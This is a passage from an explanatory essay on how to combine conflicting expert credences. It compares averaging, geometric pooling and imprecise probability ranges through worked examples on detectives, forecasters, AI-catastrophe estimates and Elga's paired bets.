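If the detectives first learn E from the gardener and then average their credences in H, which are now 1/2 and 3/4, they get 5/8. If they first average their credences in E and in "H and E", and then learn E, their credence in H is 1/4 divided by 5/12, which is 3/5. Bayesian conditioning on two pieces of evidence gives the same result in either order, and most people would think it doesn't matter which of two witnesses a detective interviews first.

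Weber advises that peers should usually take in ordinary evidence separately and then exchange views, because each then also learns what the other makes of the new evidence. In another version of the case, Richard would go from 3/5 to 4/5 if he learned of the sighting, while Siena would stay at 2/5 because she thinks it has no bearing on the murder. If they compare views after the interview, they settle on 3/5. If they compare only their credences in H beforehand, both move to 1/2, but neither hears the other's opinion of the sighting.

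He reverses the advice when only an undisputed calculation remains. Suppose Richard has a credence of 3/4 in each of two independent propositions, and Siena has a credence of 1/4 in each. If they multiply first, they get 9/16 and 1/16 for both propositions together, which average to 5/16. If they average first, they get 1/2 for each proposition and so 1/4 for both together. They should average first, because credences of 1/2, 1/2 and 5/16 are incoherent for anyone who regards the propositions as independent.

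Spreading the difference removes the problem in both examples. The detectives' range for E runs from 1/3 to 1/2, and both give "H and E" a probability of 1/4. Dividing 1/4 by each end of the range for E gives a range from 1/2 to 3/4 for H, the same range they would reach by learning E first and then spreading. For the two independent propositions, both orders give a range from 1/16 to 9/16.

Weber proves that it does not remove the problem in general. For the detectives, the problem returns when one of them has higher credences than the other in both E and "H and E". Suppose Siena gives these 50% and 10%, while Richard gives them 80% and 40%. If they learn E and then compare views, their credences in H are 20% and 50%, so the range is 20% to 50%. If they spread first and then learn E, the smallest possible ratio of "H and E" to E is 10/80 and the largest is 40/50, so the range is 12.5% to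 80%. For two independent propositions, the problem arises when each peer is more confident than the other about one of them. If Richard has credences of 3/4 and 1/4 while Siena has 1/4 and 3/4, both calculate 3/16 for the two together, so they have no disagreement to spread over. If they spread first and then multiply, they get a range of 1/16 to 9/16.

These wide ranges arise because Weber combines one person's credence in one proposition with the other person's credence in another. He could avoid them by treating the credal set as a committee, in which each member has its own credences in everything. If the detectives' set contains only their own two probability functions and the weighted averages of these, each member divides its own credence in "H and E" by its own credence in E, and the result is 20% to 50% in either order. But no member of this committee agrees with Richard about one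 proposition and with Siena about an independent one. Weber thinks such possibilities matter, since a peer can be right about one thing and wrong about another.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, questions whether dependence on order is a defect. In Yang's example, Alice gives a 90% probability to no outbreak of a disease and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these final opinions, and trusts the two experts equally, should be equally confident in each. But someone who knew their earlier opinions should trust Alice less, because she thought an outbreak unlikely. Averaging the earlier opinions and then conditioning on the outbreak gives a credence of 10/11, or about 91%, that it is severe.

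The same thing explains the gap between 5/8 and 3/5. Richard gave the sighting a probability of 1/2, and Siena gave it 1/3. When the detectives average first and condition afterwards, his opinion of the butler therefore gets a weight of 3/5 and hers gets 2/5, and 3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. When they average last, their opinions get equal weight and the result is 5/8. The order matters because averaging last ignores how well each of them predicted the evidence. A person could reasonably want to take that into account, so Weber's order problem is a weaker reason to give up averaging than it first appears. Spreading also ignores this information. In Yang's example, the range for a severe outbreak is 0 to 1 both before and after anyone learns of the outbreak, although Bob expected an outbreak and Alice did not.

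### Conflicting experts and agreed ranges

A range can also hide the difference between disagreement and shared doubt. Suppose all three AI experts had said "somewhere between 1% and 40%, and the evidence doesn't support anything narrower". The reader could adopt that range as her credence by agreeing with them. Spreading the difference gives her the same range when the experts say 1%, 10% and 40%.

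In experiments, people tend to treat conflicting estimates differently from imprecise ones. The psychologist Michael Smithson proposed that people find conflicting messages from two equally believable sources more disturbing than ambiguous messages from sources that agree. Gajdos and Vergnaud, in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, report that Smithson found support for this among students and that Laure Cabantous confirmed it with professional actuaries. In a field experiment described in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, insurers in the United States charged more for flood, earthquake and fire cover when experts agreed only on a range or gave conflicting precise figures than when the probability of a loss was well specified. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, found that people give extra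 weight to advisers who express certainty, so a conflict involving such an adviser affects their decisions differently from an equivalent imprecise belief.

These findings are about behaviour, and a common reaction to conflicting experts could still be a mistake. But there is a good reason to distinguish experts who give three different numbers from experts who all give the same range. With different numbers, the reader may think that at least two of the experts have misjudged the evidence and wonder which, a doubt that doesn't arise when they agree on a range. An interval from 1% to 40% doesn't show whether she has this doubt. Carr thinks that once a person's credences include such doubts, she no longer needs the interval.

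### Is uncertainty about the evidence enough?

Carr thinks you can have a sharp credence while doubting what the evidence supports. Her first defense of this view is that the complaint about arbitrariness also applies to ranges. If the evidence about the bag cannot justify a credence of 44% in more toothpaste over nearby alternatives, she asks, how could it justify a range of 20% to 80% over one of 20% to 80.001%?

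Carr considers three answers. First, a defender of ranges might say that the evidence permits several ranges, but a defender of sharp credences can equally say that it permits several numbers. Second, the defender of ranges might say that the only permissible range is 0 to 1 unless one knows the objective chances. Since people hardly ever know them, nearly all uncertain credences would then run from 0 to 1, and people could hardly ever be more confident of one hypothesis than of another. Third, the defender might say that a range has vague edges, because some probabilities are more compatible with the evidence than others. The natural way to represent this is to weight each probability function in the set. But a person's credence that the evidence supports each function already does this job. Carr concludes that a weighted range is just an unnecessarily complicated description of someone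 with sharp credences who is uncertain what her evidence supports.

Weber has a partial answer to the first complaint, because 1% and 40% are what the most extreme experts said. This makes the endpoints less arbitrary, but they still depend on which experts the reader heard. If she had missed the expert at 40%, her range would have stopped at 10%. Weighting would reduce this dependence and let her take account of the 98 experts who agree on 10%. But it would give her a weighted set, which Carr regards as equivalent to a sharp credence.

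Carr also answers Joyce's comparison between the coin and the die. A reader whose credence is 17% needn't believe that the chance of catastrophe is 17%, or even that her evidence supports exactly 17%. If asked whether it would be a definite mistake to bet on the die landing on one instead of on the catastrophe, she can say she isn't sure, because that depends on which credences are rational and she doubts that hers are. Carr accepts that a sharp credence is informative, but she thinks the information is about the person who has it. Others learn from it how far that person will rely on a proposition when reasoning and acting, much as a doctor learns something precise about a patient from a blood pressure reading.

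Carr argues that even if the evidence supports no number, so that there is nothing to be uncertain about, it doesn't follow that your credence should be indeterminate. It may instead be indeterminate which credence you should have. Carr compares this to a promise to pay you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture. If your trousers are a borderline case of neon yellow, it may be indeterminate whether you are owed the money. It doesn't follow that the person who made the promise has a definite duty to pay you in some indeterminate way, perhaps by hiding £100 somewhere near you.

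This reply also applies to Weber, because he describes Richard's situation in two ways that do not quite match. He says in one place that the reasonable credences extend at least from 1/4 to 3/4, and in another that the evidence suggests a specific credence somewhere in that interval, but Richard has "no clue" where. On the second description, Richard is uncertain which number is right, and Carr thinks a person with sharp credences can have this kind of uncertainty. To answer this reply, Weber has to add that Richard shouldn't assign probabilities to the different numbers.

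If the reader thinks each of the three experts is equally likely to have judged the evidence correctly, she gets 17%, or a lower number if she puts more trust in the expert who says 1%. If she refuses to give them any probabilities, every weighting is open to her, and the possible averages run from 1% to 40%. So uncertainty about the evidence leads to a sharp credence if her credences about the experts are sharp, and to a range if they are not. A defender of ranges will say that the reader's evidence about who is right is just as unspecific as her evidence about the catastrophe. Carr will say that the reader may again choose sharp credences and doubt whether they are rational. The same dispute can arise about those doubts, and Carr concedes that her approach gives no method for finding the right number at any level.

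The two approaches do differ in what the reader thinks and does. If she has a credence of 17% and serious doubts about whether it is rational, she can still say whether she thinks the catastrophe is more likely than drawing a black ball from any given urn. On the simplest view of action that Carr describes, she also chooses as anyone else with a credence of 17% would, though she may be unsure that her choice is rational. If her credence is instead 1% to 40%, she has no view about many of these comparisons, and her committee may disagree about what she should do.

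So an imprecise credence can leave a person with no view about which of two events is more likely, which uncertainty about the evidence cannot do. Levi and Joyce think that some evidence makes this the only reasonable response. Carr sees no reason why messy evidence should call for messy attitudes. A reader who accepts Carr's argument can still answer "1% to 40%", because Carr claims only that a sharp credence is always permissible, but that reader can no longer say that the experts' disagreement requires a range.

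## Does averaging lose what the experts agree on?

Carr's argument leaves the reader free to choose a number. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosophers Elkin and Wheeler argue that choosing one has a drawback, whether or not the evidence is specific. Experts who disagree about the probabilities of two events may still agree that neither event has any bearing on the other. Averaging the experts' opinions usually loses this agreement, and Elkin and Wheeler think people should keep it by adopting a set of probability functions instead.

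### Two principles

Elkin and Wheeler propose two conditions on any good response to a disagreement between peers. Under one of them, the Reasonable Range Principle, nobody should end up with a credence below the peers' lowest or above their highest. For the three AI experts, those limits are 1% and 40%.

The principle rules out suspending judgement by moving to 50% in response to disagreement. If one peer is 80% confident of rain and another is 90% confident, both think rain is much more likely than heads on a fair coin. It would be foolish to abandon this shared view because they disagree about the exact figure. Moving to 50% would be even stranger for the reader of the AI estimates, since she would become more worried than any of the experts.

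The principle also rules out multiplying the odds, which would make two doctors with credences of 0.97 and 0.96 in a dosage more confident than either was before. Elkin and Wheeler object that the second doctor is slightly more worried about a mistake than the first, so the first has no reason to become less worried unless he thinks his colleague's judgement is biased away from the truth. But if the doctors reached their views independently, each doctor's view is some evidence that the other did not make a mistake. In a later survey, *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew present the doctors as an intuitive case against the principle, and find such cases even more compelling when people have different private information. The principle therefore suits peers with exactly the same evidence better than it suits AI experts, who share only some of theirs.

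The second condition is the Preservation of Irrelevant Evidence Principle, or PIE. Suppose every peer believes that her credence in A should stay the same whether or not B is true, and still believes this once they all know that they disagree. Then B should also be irrelevant to A after they resolve their disagreement.

### Heads and rain

In Elkin and Wheeler's example, two meteorologists have the same data about tomorrow's weather in Riga and the same information about a biased coin. The first gives rain a probability of 40% and heads a probability of 20%. The second gives rain 55% and heads 60%. Both are sure the coin has nothing to do with the weather, so each multiplies their two probabilities to get the probability of heads and rain together.

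| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average | If coin and rain are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and rain | 8% | 33% | 20.5% | 19% |
| Heads, no rain | 12% | 27% | 19.5% | 21% |
| Tails and rain | 32% | 22% | 27% | 28.5% |
| Tails, no rain | 48% | 18% | 33% | 31.5% |

Both forecasters considered the coin and the rain independent, but their averaged probabilities make them dependent. The averages are 47.5% for rain and 40% for heads, so if the two were independent, heads and rain together would have a probability of 0.475 × 0.4 = 19%. But the average of the forecasters' 8% and 33% is 20.5%. So if they adopt the averages and then see the coin land heads, their credence in rain should rise to 0.205 / 0.4, or about 51%. If it lands tails, their credence should fall to 45%.

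This happens because the second forecaster thought heads three times as likely as the first did. If the coin lands heads, the second forecaster's opinion gets three quarters of the weight and the first's gets one quarter, so the averaged probability of rain given heads is 1/4 × 40% + 3/4 × 55% = 51.25%. The gap between 20.5% and 19% is a quarter of the product of their two disagreements, 1/4 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.015. It disappears if they agree about either the coin or the rain. Unequal weights make the gap smaller but remove it only if one forecaster gets all the weight. Elkin and Wheeler call this "conciliation by ultimatum", because the other forecaster has to give up her opinion.

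The reader of the AI estimates could run into the same problem. Suppose the experts at 1%, 10% and 40% also give probabilities of 20%, 30% and 60% to a large earthquake in California before the same date, and all agree that an earthquake would have no effect on AI. If the reader averages their whole probability functions, her credence in the AI catastrophe is 17%. It rises to about 25% if the earthquake happens, and falls to about 12.5% if she learns that there will be no earthquake.

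### Betting on both answers

Elkin and Wheeler report that Lehrer and Wagner thought such losses were of "negligible epistemic significance", and that Jon Williamson would deny that PIE should constrain rational belief at all. Elkin and Wheeler reply that violating PIE is irrational, and they use a series of bets to argue for this.

Suppose the forecasters adopt the averaged probabilities but still believe the coin is irrelevant to the weather. A gambler trades four tickets with them, pricing the first two by the averaged probabilities and the other two by the probabilities that independence requires.

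| Ticket | Forecasters | Price | Value on the averaged probabilities | Value if coin and rain are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 on heads and rain | sell | €20.50 | €20.50 | €19.00 |
| €225 on tails and rain | sell | €60.75 | €60.75 | €64.13 |
| €70 on heads and rain | buy | €13.30 | €14.35 | €13.30 |
| €120 on tails and rain | buy | €34.20 | €32.40 | €34.20 |

The forecasters sell the first two tickets for €81.25, which is fair on the averaged probabilities, but the tickets are worth about €83.13 if the coin and the rain are independent. They buy the other two for €47.50, which is fair if the events are independent, but these tickets are worth only €46.75 on the averaged probabilities. So the forecasters should expect to lose 75 cents on the four tickets if they use the averaged probabilities, and about €1.88 if they treat the events as independent.

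In the paper's preprint, the fourth ticket costs €32.20. This seems to be a mistake, because 0.285 × 120 is 34.20, and at the lower price the forecasters would expect to gain on both calculations. Even at the corrected price, they expect to lose money but aren't certain to. They make €33.75 if it stays dry and €3.75 if it rains and the coin lands heads. If it rains and the coin lands tails, they lose €71.25.

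Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, gives an example of a guaranteed loss. One forecaster gives rain 40% and heads 20%, and the other gives rain 60% and heads 80%. Their probabilities for tails and rain average 22%. But their average probabilities for rain and for tails are 50% each, so if the two are independent, the probability of both should be 25%. A gambler buys a ticket from the forecasters for $22 that pays $100 on tails and rain, then sells them an identical ticket for $25. The forecasters lose $3 whatever happens.

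This version also makes their mistake easier to see. They gave the same ticket two prices because they used two different probability functions. An average of probability functions is itself a probability function, so someone who used the average for everything would price the ticket at $22 both times, and the gambler could not exploit her. The bets therefore show that it is a mistake to average and then bet as if the events were still independent, but not that averaging itself is a mistake.

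Elkin and Wheeler foresee this reply. If the forecasters stand by the average, they must think the coin is informative about the weather, and they should be willing to pay to see how it lands. Suppose, in the original example, that someone offers them a ticket for €49 that pays €100 if it rains. At a credence of 47.5% they should refuse it. If they could see the coin first, they would buy the ticket after heads, when they would value it at €51.25, and refuse it after tails. Since they give heads a probability of 40%, seeing the coin is worth 0.4 × €2.25, or 90 cents, to them. Elkin and Wheeler think it absurd to pay even a fraction of a cent for this, and say that it would make it easy for people to exploit the forecasters by selling them useless information.

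### Keeping the set without the averages

Elkin and Wheeler propose instead that both forecasters adopt the set containing their two original probability functions. The range for rain is then 40% to 55%, which satisfies the Reasonable Range Principle. The coin is irrelevant to the rain under each function in the set, so the range doesn't change after the coin lands, and PIE is satisfied too.

This works only if the set contains nothing but the forecasters' own probability functions. Levi requires a credal set to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The convex version of the forecasters' set therefore includes the halfway average, on which heads makes rain more likely. Every other average that gives weight to both functions has the same defect to some degree. For this reason, Elkin and Wheeler allow convex sets but don't require them.

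The two sets give the same range for every proposition, before and after the coin lands, because an average lies between the values it averages. Only the sets themselves show whether all their members make the coin irrelevant. If the reader added all the averages to the three AI experts' functions, some functions in her set would give the catastrophe a different probability after an earthquake, though none of the experts' functions would.

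Elkin and Wheeler make a similar point by adding a second pair of forecasters with the same credences in heads and in rain as the first pair. The third forecaster thinks heads raises the chance of rain from 40% to 55%, while the fourth thinks it lowers the chance from 55% to 40%. Elkin and Wheeler say that if all four pooled their opinions, you could not tell the four from the original pair by the ranges alone. This is true for heads, rain, rain given heads, and heads and rain together, but not for rain given tails, which ranges from 40% to 55% for the original pair and from about 36% to 78% for the four. Adding the averages is a cleaner illustration because it leaves every range unchanged.

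Levi has a reason to include the averages, because he thinks people who begin a joint inquiry should not rule out potential compromises between their views. Whether the forecasters should rule out this compromise depends on whether they could ever reasonably treat the coin as evidence about the rain.

### Is the coin evidence about the forecasters?

Someone who conciliates by averaging can say that how the coin lands is evidence about the forecasters, though not directly about the weather. If it lands heads, she has some reason to trust the second forecaster more, because that forecaster gave heads a much higher probability. If she does, she should also move towards that forecaster's view of the rain.

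Elkin and Wheeler accept this reasoning in another case. Two urns have the same mixture of balls, 99 of one colour and one of the other. One peer believes that both urns contain 99 red balls and one white, and the other believes that both contain 99 white balls and one red. Each assumes that the other agrees. At first, both think that a draw from the first urn is irrelevant to a draw from the second, because each thinks she already knows what is in the urns. Once they discover that they disagree, they should consider the first draw highly relevant. This is why PIE applies only if nobody changes her mind about irrelevance after learning of the disagreement.

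Averaging handles the urns very well. The peers' averaged credence that a ball from the second urn will be red is 50%. If they draw a red ball from the first urn, the first peer becomes 99 times as likely as the second to be right, and their credence in red from the second urn rises to about 98%. Averaging lets a draw from one urn change their credence about the other, which is what they need here, although the same feature produced a spurious connection between a coin and the weather.

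The urns differ from the coin and the weather because whoever is right about one urn must be right about the other. Averaging the two forecasters' functions also assumes that one of them is right about everything, and that each is equally likely to be that one. This may be partly true of real forecasters, since someone who misreads data about a coin may also misread data about the weather. But hardly anyone would think a single coin toss should raise their trust in a forecaster's view of the weather from one half to three quarters.

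Someone who thinks the two skills are unrelated can adopt a different sharp credence by treating four possibilities as equally likely: the first forecaster is right about both questions, the second is right about both, or each is right about a different one, which can happen in two ways. These give heads and rain probabilities of 8%, 33%, 11% and 24%, which average 19%. Her credence in rain is 47.5% and stays there however the coin lands. She satisfies both of Elkin and Wheeler's principles with a single probability function, so the example does not show that conciliation needs a set. If she is undecided about whether the skills go together, and gives each answer a probability of one half, her credence in heads and rain is 19.75%, and seeing heads would raise her credence in rain only to about 49%.

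The reader of the AI estimates can do the same. Being right about earthquakes in California is no sign of being right about AI, so she can average the experts' opinions on each subject separately, and her credence in the AI catastrophe will stay at 17% after an earthquake. A warning sign about AI, however, should change how much she trusts each expert. In the earlier example, that change alone raised her credence to about 29%. If she had followed PIE and kept the three experts' probability functions as an unweighted set, her range would have stayed at 1% to 40%.

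Averaging by subject is incomplete because it doesn't settle which questions are separate, and opinions about most subjects are connected in complicated ways. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) observe in *Jeffrey Pooling* that philosophers have written much more about whether to split the difference with a peer on one question than about how your other opinions should then change.

Geometric pooling is a more mechanical alternative. According to Pettigrew, it succeeds where linear pooling fails, including in preserving independence. If the forecasters take the geometric mean of their probabilities in each row of the table and rescale the four results to add up to 100%, they get 47.4% for rain, 38.0% for heads and 18.0% for both together. The last number is the product of the other two, so rain and heads remain independent, and all three numbers are within the forecasters' ranges.

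But geometric pooling can break the Reasonable Range Principle in other cases. Suppose two experts both give an AI catastrophe 10%. One gives 80% to AI going well and 10% to its stalling, and the other reverses those figures. If the reader pools their opinions about all three outcomes geometrically, her credence in the catastrophe is about 15%, higher than either expert's. Elkin and Pettigrew compare many pooling methods against a list of such conditions and find that only one, which uses sets of probability functions, meets them all. They don't conclude that everyone should use it, because they doubt that any one method is right for every purpose.

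You don't need to preserve every independence judgement that experts share. On a fair die, "an even number" and "at most two" happen to be independent, and two people who disagree about how a die is loaded might both assign probabilities that make these events independent by coincidence. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) similarly distinguishes independence among the basic events in a model, which a modeller may well want to preserve, from independence between complicated combinations of them, which seems to have little descriptive value. PIE is most plausible when the experts have a reason to think two things are unrelated, as the forecasters do with a coin and the weather.

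### One proposition, two prices

PIE doesn't apply to a person who only wants a credence in one proposition. If the reader cares only about the AI catastrophe, she has no judgement of independence to preserve, and both 17% and the range from 1% to 40% satisfy the Reasonable Range Principle. Elkin and Wheeler also say that some disagreements should leave people more uncertain than before, and that an average can't reflect this. Elkin, writing about precaution, says that a combined expert probability is likely to be "more precise than warranted" for decision-makers. But this is the evidential argument for ranges again, and a sharp credence can also reflect some of the uncertainty by being less resilient.

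Elkin and Wheeler have another argument that does apply to a single proposition. They follow a tradition that identifies a credence with a fair price. A forecaster with a credence of 40% in rain would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and would sell one for 40 cents or more. The second forecaster's fair price is 55 cents. If someone offers them a ticket for 50 cents, only the second will want to buy it. Elkin and Wheeler think she should take the first forecaster's refusal as a signal that she may be about to overpay, and lower her highest buying price to 40 cents. If someone wants to buy a ticket from them for 50 cents, only the first will want to sell, so he should raise his lowest selling price to 55 cents.

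Both forecasters then have the same buying price, 40 cents, and the same selling price, 55 cents, which are the lower and upper probabilities of rain. At prices in between, neither will buy or sell. Elkin and Wheeler point out that both prices are precise. Ignoring the difficulty of collecting the winnings, the result for the three AI experts would be a buying price of €1 and a selling price of €40 for a ticket that pays €100 if the catastrophe happens.

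Elkin and Wheeler use the same reasoning against staying steadfast. If the second forecaster insists on 55 cents after the first has adopted the two prices, the first thinks she stands to lose money whenever she pays more than 40 cents. Neither thinks the first forecaster's own prices expose him to an expected loss. So the second takes a risk that her peer avoids, and since she considers him her equal, she has no good reason to take it. Elkin and Wheeler accuse Kelly of confusing a lack of evidence about who reasoned better with a lack of any evidence at all. Kelly would again reply that the data themselves favour whoever read them correctly.

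Elkin and Wheeler accept that if nine out of ten peers agree, it may be reasonable for the tenth to adopt their opinion and for the nine not to change theirs at all. So even on their view, the reader should use the most extreme estimates as her buying and selling prices only if she has no evidence, such as a large majority, that favours some of the experts over others.

The price argument is also one-sided. The first forecaster's refusal to pay 50 cents gives the second a reason to think the ticket is worth less than she thought, but her willingness to pay it gives him an equally strong reason to think it is worth more. If they are equally good judges, this seems to support a price in the middle. They would replace that price with a gap only if they thought making a bad deal was worse than missing a good one.

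Elkin defends this preference by appealing to regret. In his example, you think a television is worth $500, the shop's price. Your friend, who knows as much about televisions as you do, thinks you could get it for less elsewhere. You buy it anyway and then find it online for $400. You would have avoided the regret by lowering your buying price to match your friend's. But suppose the shop had asked $550 and your friend had thought the television worth $600. You refuse to buy it, then find that everyone else charges $600. You would regret that too, but under Elkin's principle you would have kept your price of $500, because the principle counts only the risks of buying too high and selling too low. Elkin and Pettigrew include a version of the principle, called No Regrets, in their list. They admit that it is quite strong, since it protects every member of the group from overpaying or underselling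 by that member's own estimate.

This matters to a reader deciding whether to take precautions. A precaution that costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100 in the catastrophe is worth about as much to her as a ticket that pays 100 if the catastrophe happens. If she never pays more than her buying price of 1, she will not take the precaution, although two of the three experts think it is well worth its cost. If she already had the precaution and someone offered her 35 units to give it up, she would refuse, because her selling price is 40, although those two experts disagree about whether she should. Her choices would then depend on whether she already had the precaution, even though her credence and the three estimates are the same in both cases.

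## Why does Elga think a rational credence must be a single number?

Anyone whose credence is a range must decide how that range should guide her actions. Elkin and Wheeler's two prices are one answer. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga argues that there is no good answer and concludes that a perfectly rational person always has sharp credences.

Someone with a sharp credence can choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the act's possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. Elga's example is a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is 20%, the bet's expected value is 0.2 × $50 − 0.8 × $4 = $6.80, so she should take it. If her credence runs from 5% to 60%, the expected value runs from −$1.30 to $28.40, and she needs a further rule to decide whether to bet.

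In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler divides Elga's argument into a normative claim and a descriptive one. The normative claim is that a rational person will never make a certain pair of choices. The descriptive claim is that people with sharp credences never make both choices, while no promising decision rule for imprecise credences forbids doing so.

### Two bets and a sure gain

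Let H be any proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Elga offers you two bets on H, one immediately after the other.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

You know in advance that both offers are coming. Between the offers, you learn nothing relevant to H, lose no evidence, and don't change your mind about how to interpret your evidence. You care only about money and value every dollar equally. Elga makes this assumption about money for convenience and says that he could adapt the bets to other scales of value. He also assumes that taking a bet has no bearing on H, as it might if you were a baseball player betting on a World Series you were about to play in.

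Anyone who takes both bets wins one and loses the other, so she gains $5 whatever happens. For someone who is 90% confident in H, Bet B alone is better, with an expected value of $12.50. But someone who rejects both gets nothing, even though she could see in advance that accepting both would guarantee her $5. The argument's main premise is therefore that a perfectly rational person in this situation will accept at least one of the bets.

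Elga admits that he has no further argument for this premise. He asks readers to imagine someone who knows all these facts, cares only about money, and rejects both bets. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, thinks that no argument is needed, and that rejecting both "would just be a stupid thing to do". The premise resembles the point of Elkin's example, in which the forecasters lose $3 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Elga's pair instead guarantees a gain, and the mistake is to reject both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammond published a very similar example in 1988 when discussing Levi's decision rule.

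Someone with a sharp credence can't make this mistake. If her credence in H is x, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, which is positive when x is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars, which is positive when x is above 40%. Every number is below 60% or above 40%, so she will want at least one of the bets, and she will want both if x is between 40% and 60%.

Now suppose that your credence in H is 10% to 80%, the range that Elga uses. Bet A is worth $12.50 at the bottom of the range and −$5 at the top. Bet B is worth −$7.50 at the bottom and $10 at the top. Committee members above 60% vote against Bet A and members below 40% vote against Bet B, but no member votes against both. If you may reject a bet whenever some member opposes it, you can reject Bet A because one member opposes it and then Bet B because another does. You then miss out on the $5, although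 every member wanted you to take at least one of the bets.

### Betting on an AI catastrophe

These bets don't work for an AI catastrophe, because nobody can collect the $15 if it kills everyone. In real bets on the end of the world, the person who thinks it unlikely pays in advance, so the bet is a loan that the other person repays only if the world survives. Caplan (2017), an economist, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will end the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a similar bet with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date.

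Two such loans can play the part of Bets A and B. Elga's paper contains no such version, and the figures here are invented to fit the example of the three experts. Suppose that the reader's friend offers her these bets on the AI catastrophe, one straight after the other:

| | Now | Later, if there is no catastrophe | Later, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | pay $80 | receive $100 | nothing |
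| Bet B | receive $90 | repay $100 | nothing |
| Both bets | gain $10 | nothing | nothing |

If her credence in the catastrophe is p, Bet A is worth 100(1 − p) − 80 dollars, so she should take it if p is below 20%. Bet B is worth 90 − 100(1 − p) dollars, so she should take it if p is above 10%. The bets have these expected values for the three experts, and for a reader who has averaged their estimates:

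| Credence in the catastrophe | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $19 | −$9 | $10 |
| 10% | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| 17% | $3 | $7 | $10 |
| 40% | −$20 | $30 | $10 |

If the reader's credence is instead the range from 1% to 40%, her committee splits over each bet, so each looks optional. Under Elkin and Wheeler's prices, she would refuse both if she considered each bet on its own. Her lower probability for "no catastrophe" is 60% and her upper probability is 99%, so she would pay at most $60 for a promise of $100 if there is no catastrophe, and would sell one for no less than $99. Her friend offers to sell her one for $80 and to buy another from her for $90. She refuses both offers, although accepting both would earn her a certain $10.

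The thresholds of 10% and 20% depend on several assumptions. A dollar now must be worth a full dollar to her even if the catastrophe comes, which might be true if she has time to spend it. A dollar after the catastrophe must be worth nothing, and a dollar after the date passes safely must be worth as much as a dollar now. Both sides must be certain to pay what they owe, and the bets must not affect whether the catastrophe happens.

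The assumption about future dollars is the least realistic. Caplan saw his first bet mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation, since at that rate he could have turned his $100 into $200 by 2030 without betting. Suppose the experts' date is ten years away and savings earn 2% a year above inflation. A promise of $100 on that date is then worth about $82 today, even to someone who is sure there will be no catastrophe, so every member of the committee would accept $90 now in exchange for it. To make the members disagree again, the friend would have to reduce the immediate payments in the same proportion, to about $66 and $74. The thresholds would still be 20% and 10%, and the certain gain would be about $8.

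Narrowing her range wouldn't solve the reader's problem because, as Elga points out, a suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence. If her range were 16% to 18%, her friend could charge her $82.50 for a promise of $100 and offer her $83.50 for the same promise in return. The thresholds would then be 17.5% and 16.5%, both inside her range, and she would pass up a certain $1 by refusing both bets. Because both thresholds must fall inside the range, the certain gain is always smaller than the width of the range multiplied by the later payment. For a range of 1% to 40% and a payment of $100, it can be any amount below $39.

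### Rules that permit too much or too little

Suppose a person with an imprecise credence may refuse Bet A, and may refuse Bet B if nobody has offered her anything else. Suppose also that having refused Bet A makes no difference to what she may do about Bet B. Then she may refuse both bets. A defender of imprecise credences has to accept this result or find a decision rule that conflicts with one of the three suppositions.

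A permissive rule lets a person with an imprecise credence choose any option unless all the probability functions that make up her credence count against it. Elga thinks this is the most natural kind of rule for such a person, because if the evidence is too unspecific to fix one number, it would be no surprise if it were also too unspecific to fix one choice. He counts the rules of Levi, Walley and several others as permissive, and he objects to all of them because they allow people to refuse both bets.

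Levi accepts this because he thinks that forbidding it would make people's probability judgements too rigid over time. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would refuse to bet either on or against an event at odds of 1:2, and he commented that cowards may be rational. Elga originally included among the permissive rules a form of maximin expected utility, on which a person chooses the act whose worst expected value across the credal set is highest. Elga (2012) withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

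The rules Elga calls strict are at the other extreme and leave the person no discretion. Under the midpoint rule, she bets as though her credence were the midpoint of her range. For a range of 10% to 80% the midpoint is 45%, so she accepts both of the original bets. For the reader's range it is 20.5%, so she refuses Bet A, worth −$0.50 at that credence, and accepts Bet B, worth $10.50.

The midpoint rule removes the reason for having a range. Under this rule, someone whose credence in more toothpaste is 10% to 80% would have to value a ticket that pays $100 on toothpaste at exactly $45. Elga argues that it is just as strange to suppose that the evidence about the bag requires a price of exactly $45 as to suppose that it requires a credence of exactly 45%. Likewise, a reader who thinks that three conflicting estimates cannot support a credence of 20.5% would have to explain why they require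 her to pay up to $79.50, and no more, for a promise of $100 if there is no catastrophe. Like the range itself, the price would depend entirely on the two most extreme estimates.

Elga concludes that a good rule must forbid her to refuse both bets but allow her to take or refuse Bet B when it is offered alone. He can think of only three kinds of rule that do this, and all of them make her refusal of Bet A relevant to what she should do next.

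### Narrowing the range

On one of these rules, a person's credence narrows when she acts, so that her later actions fit the earlier one. If her credence in H is 10% to 80% and she refuses Bet A, the committee members who wanted her to accept it drop out. Her credence is then 60% to 80%, all the remaining members favour Bet B, and she takes it. If someone had offered her only Bet B, her credence would not have narrowed beforehand, and she could have refused.

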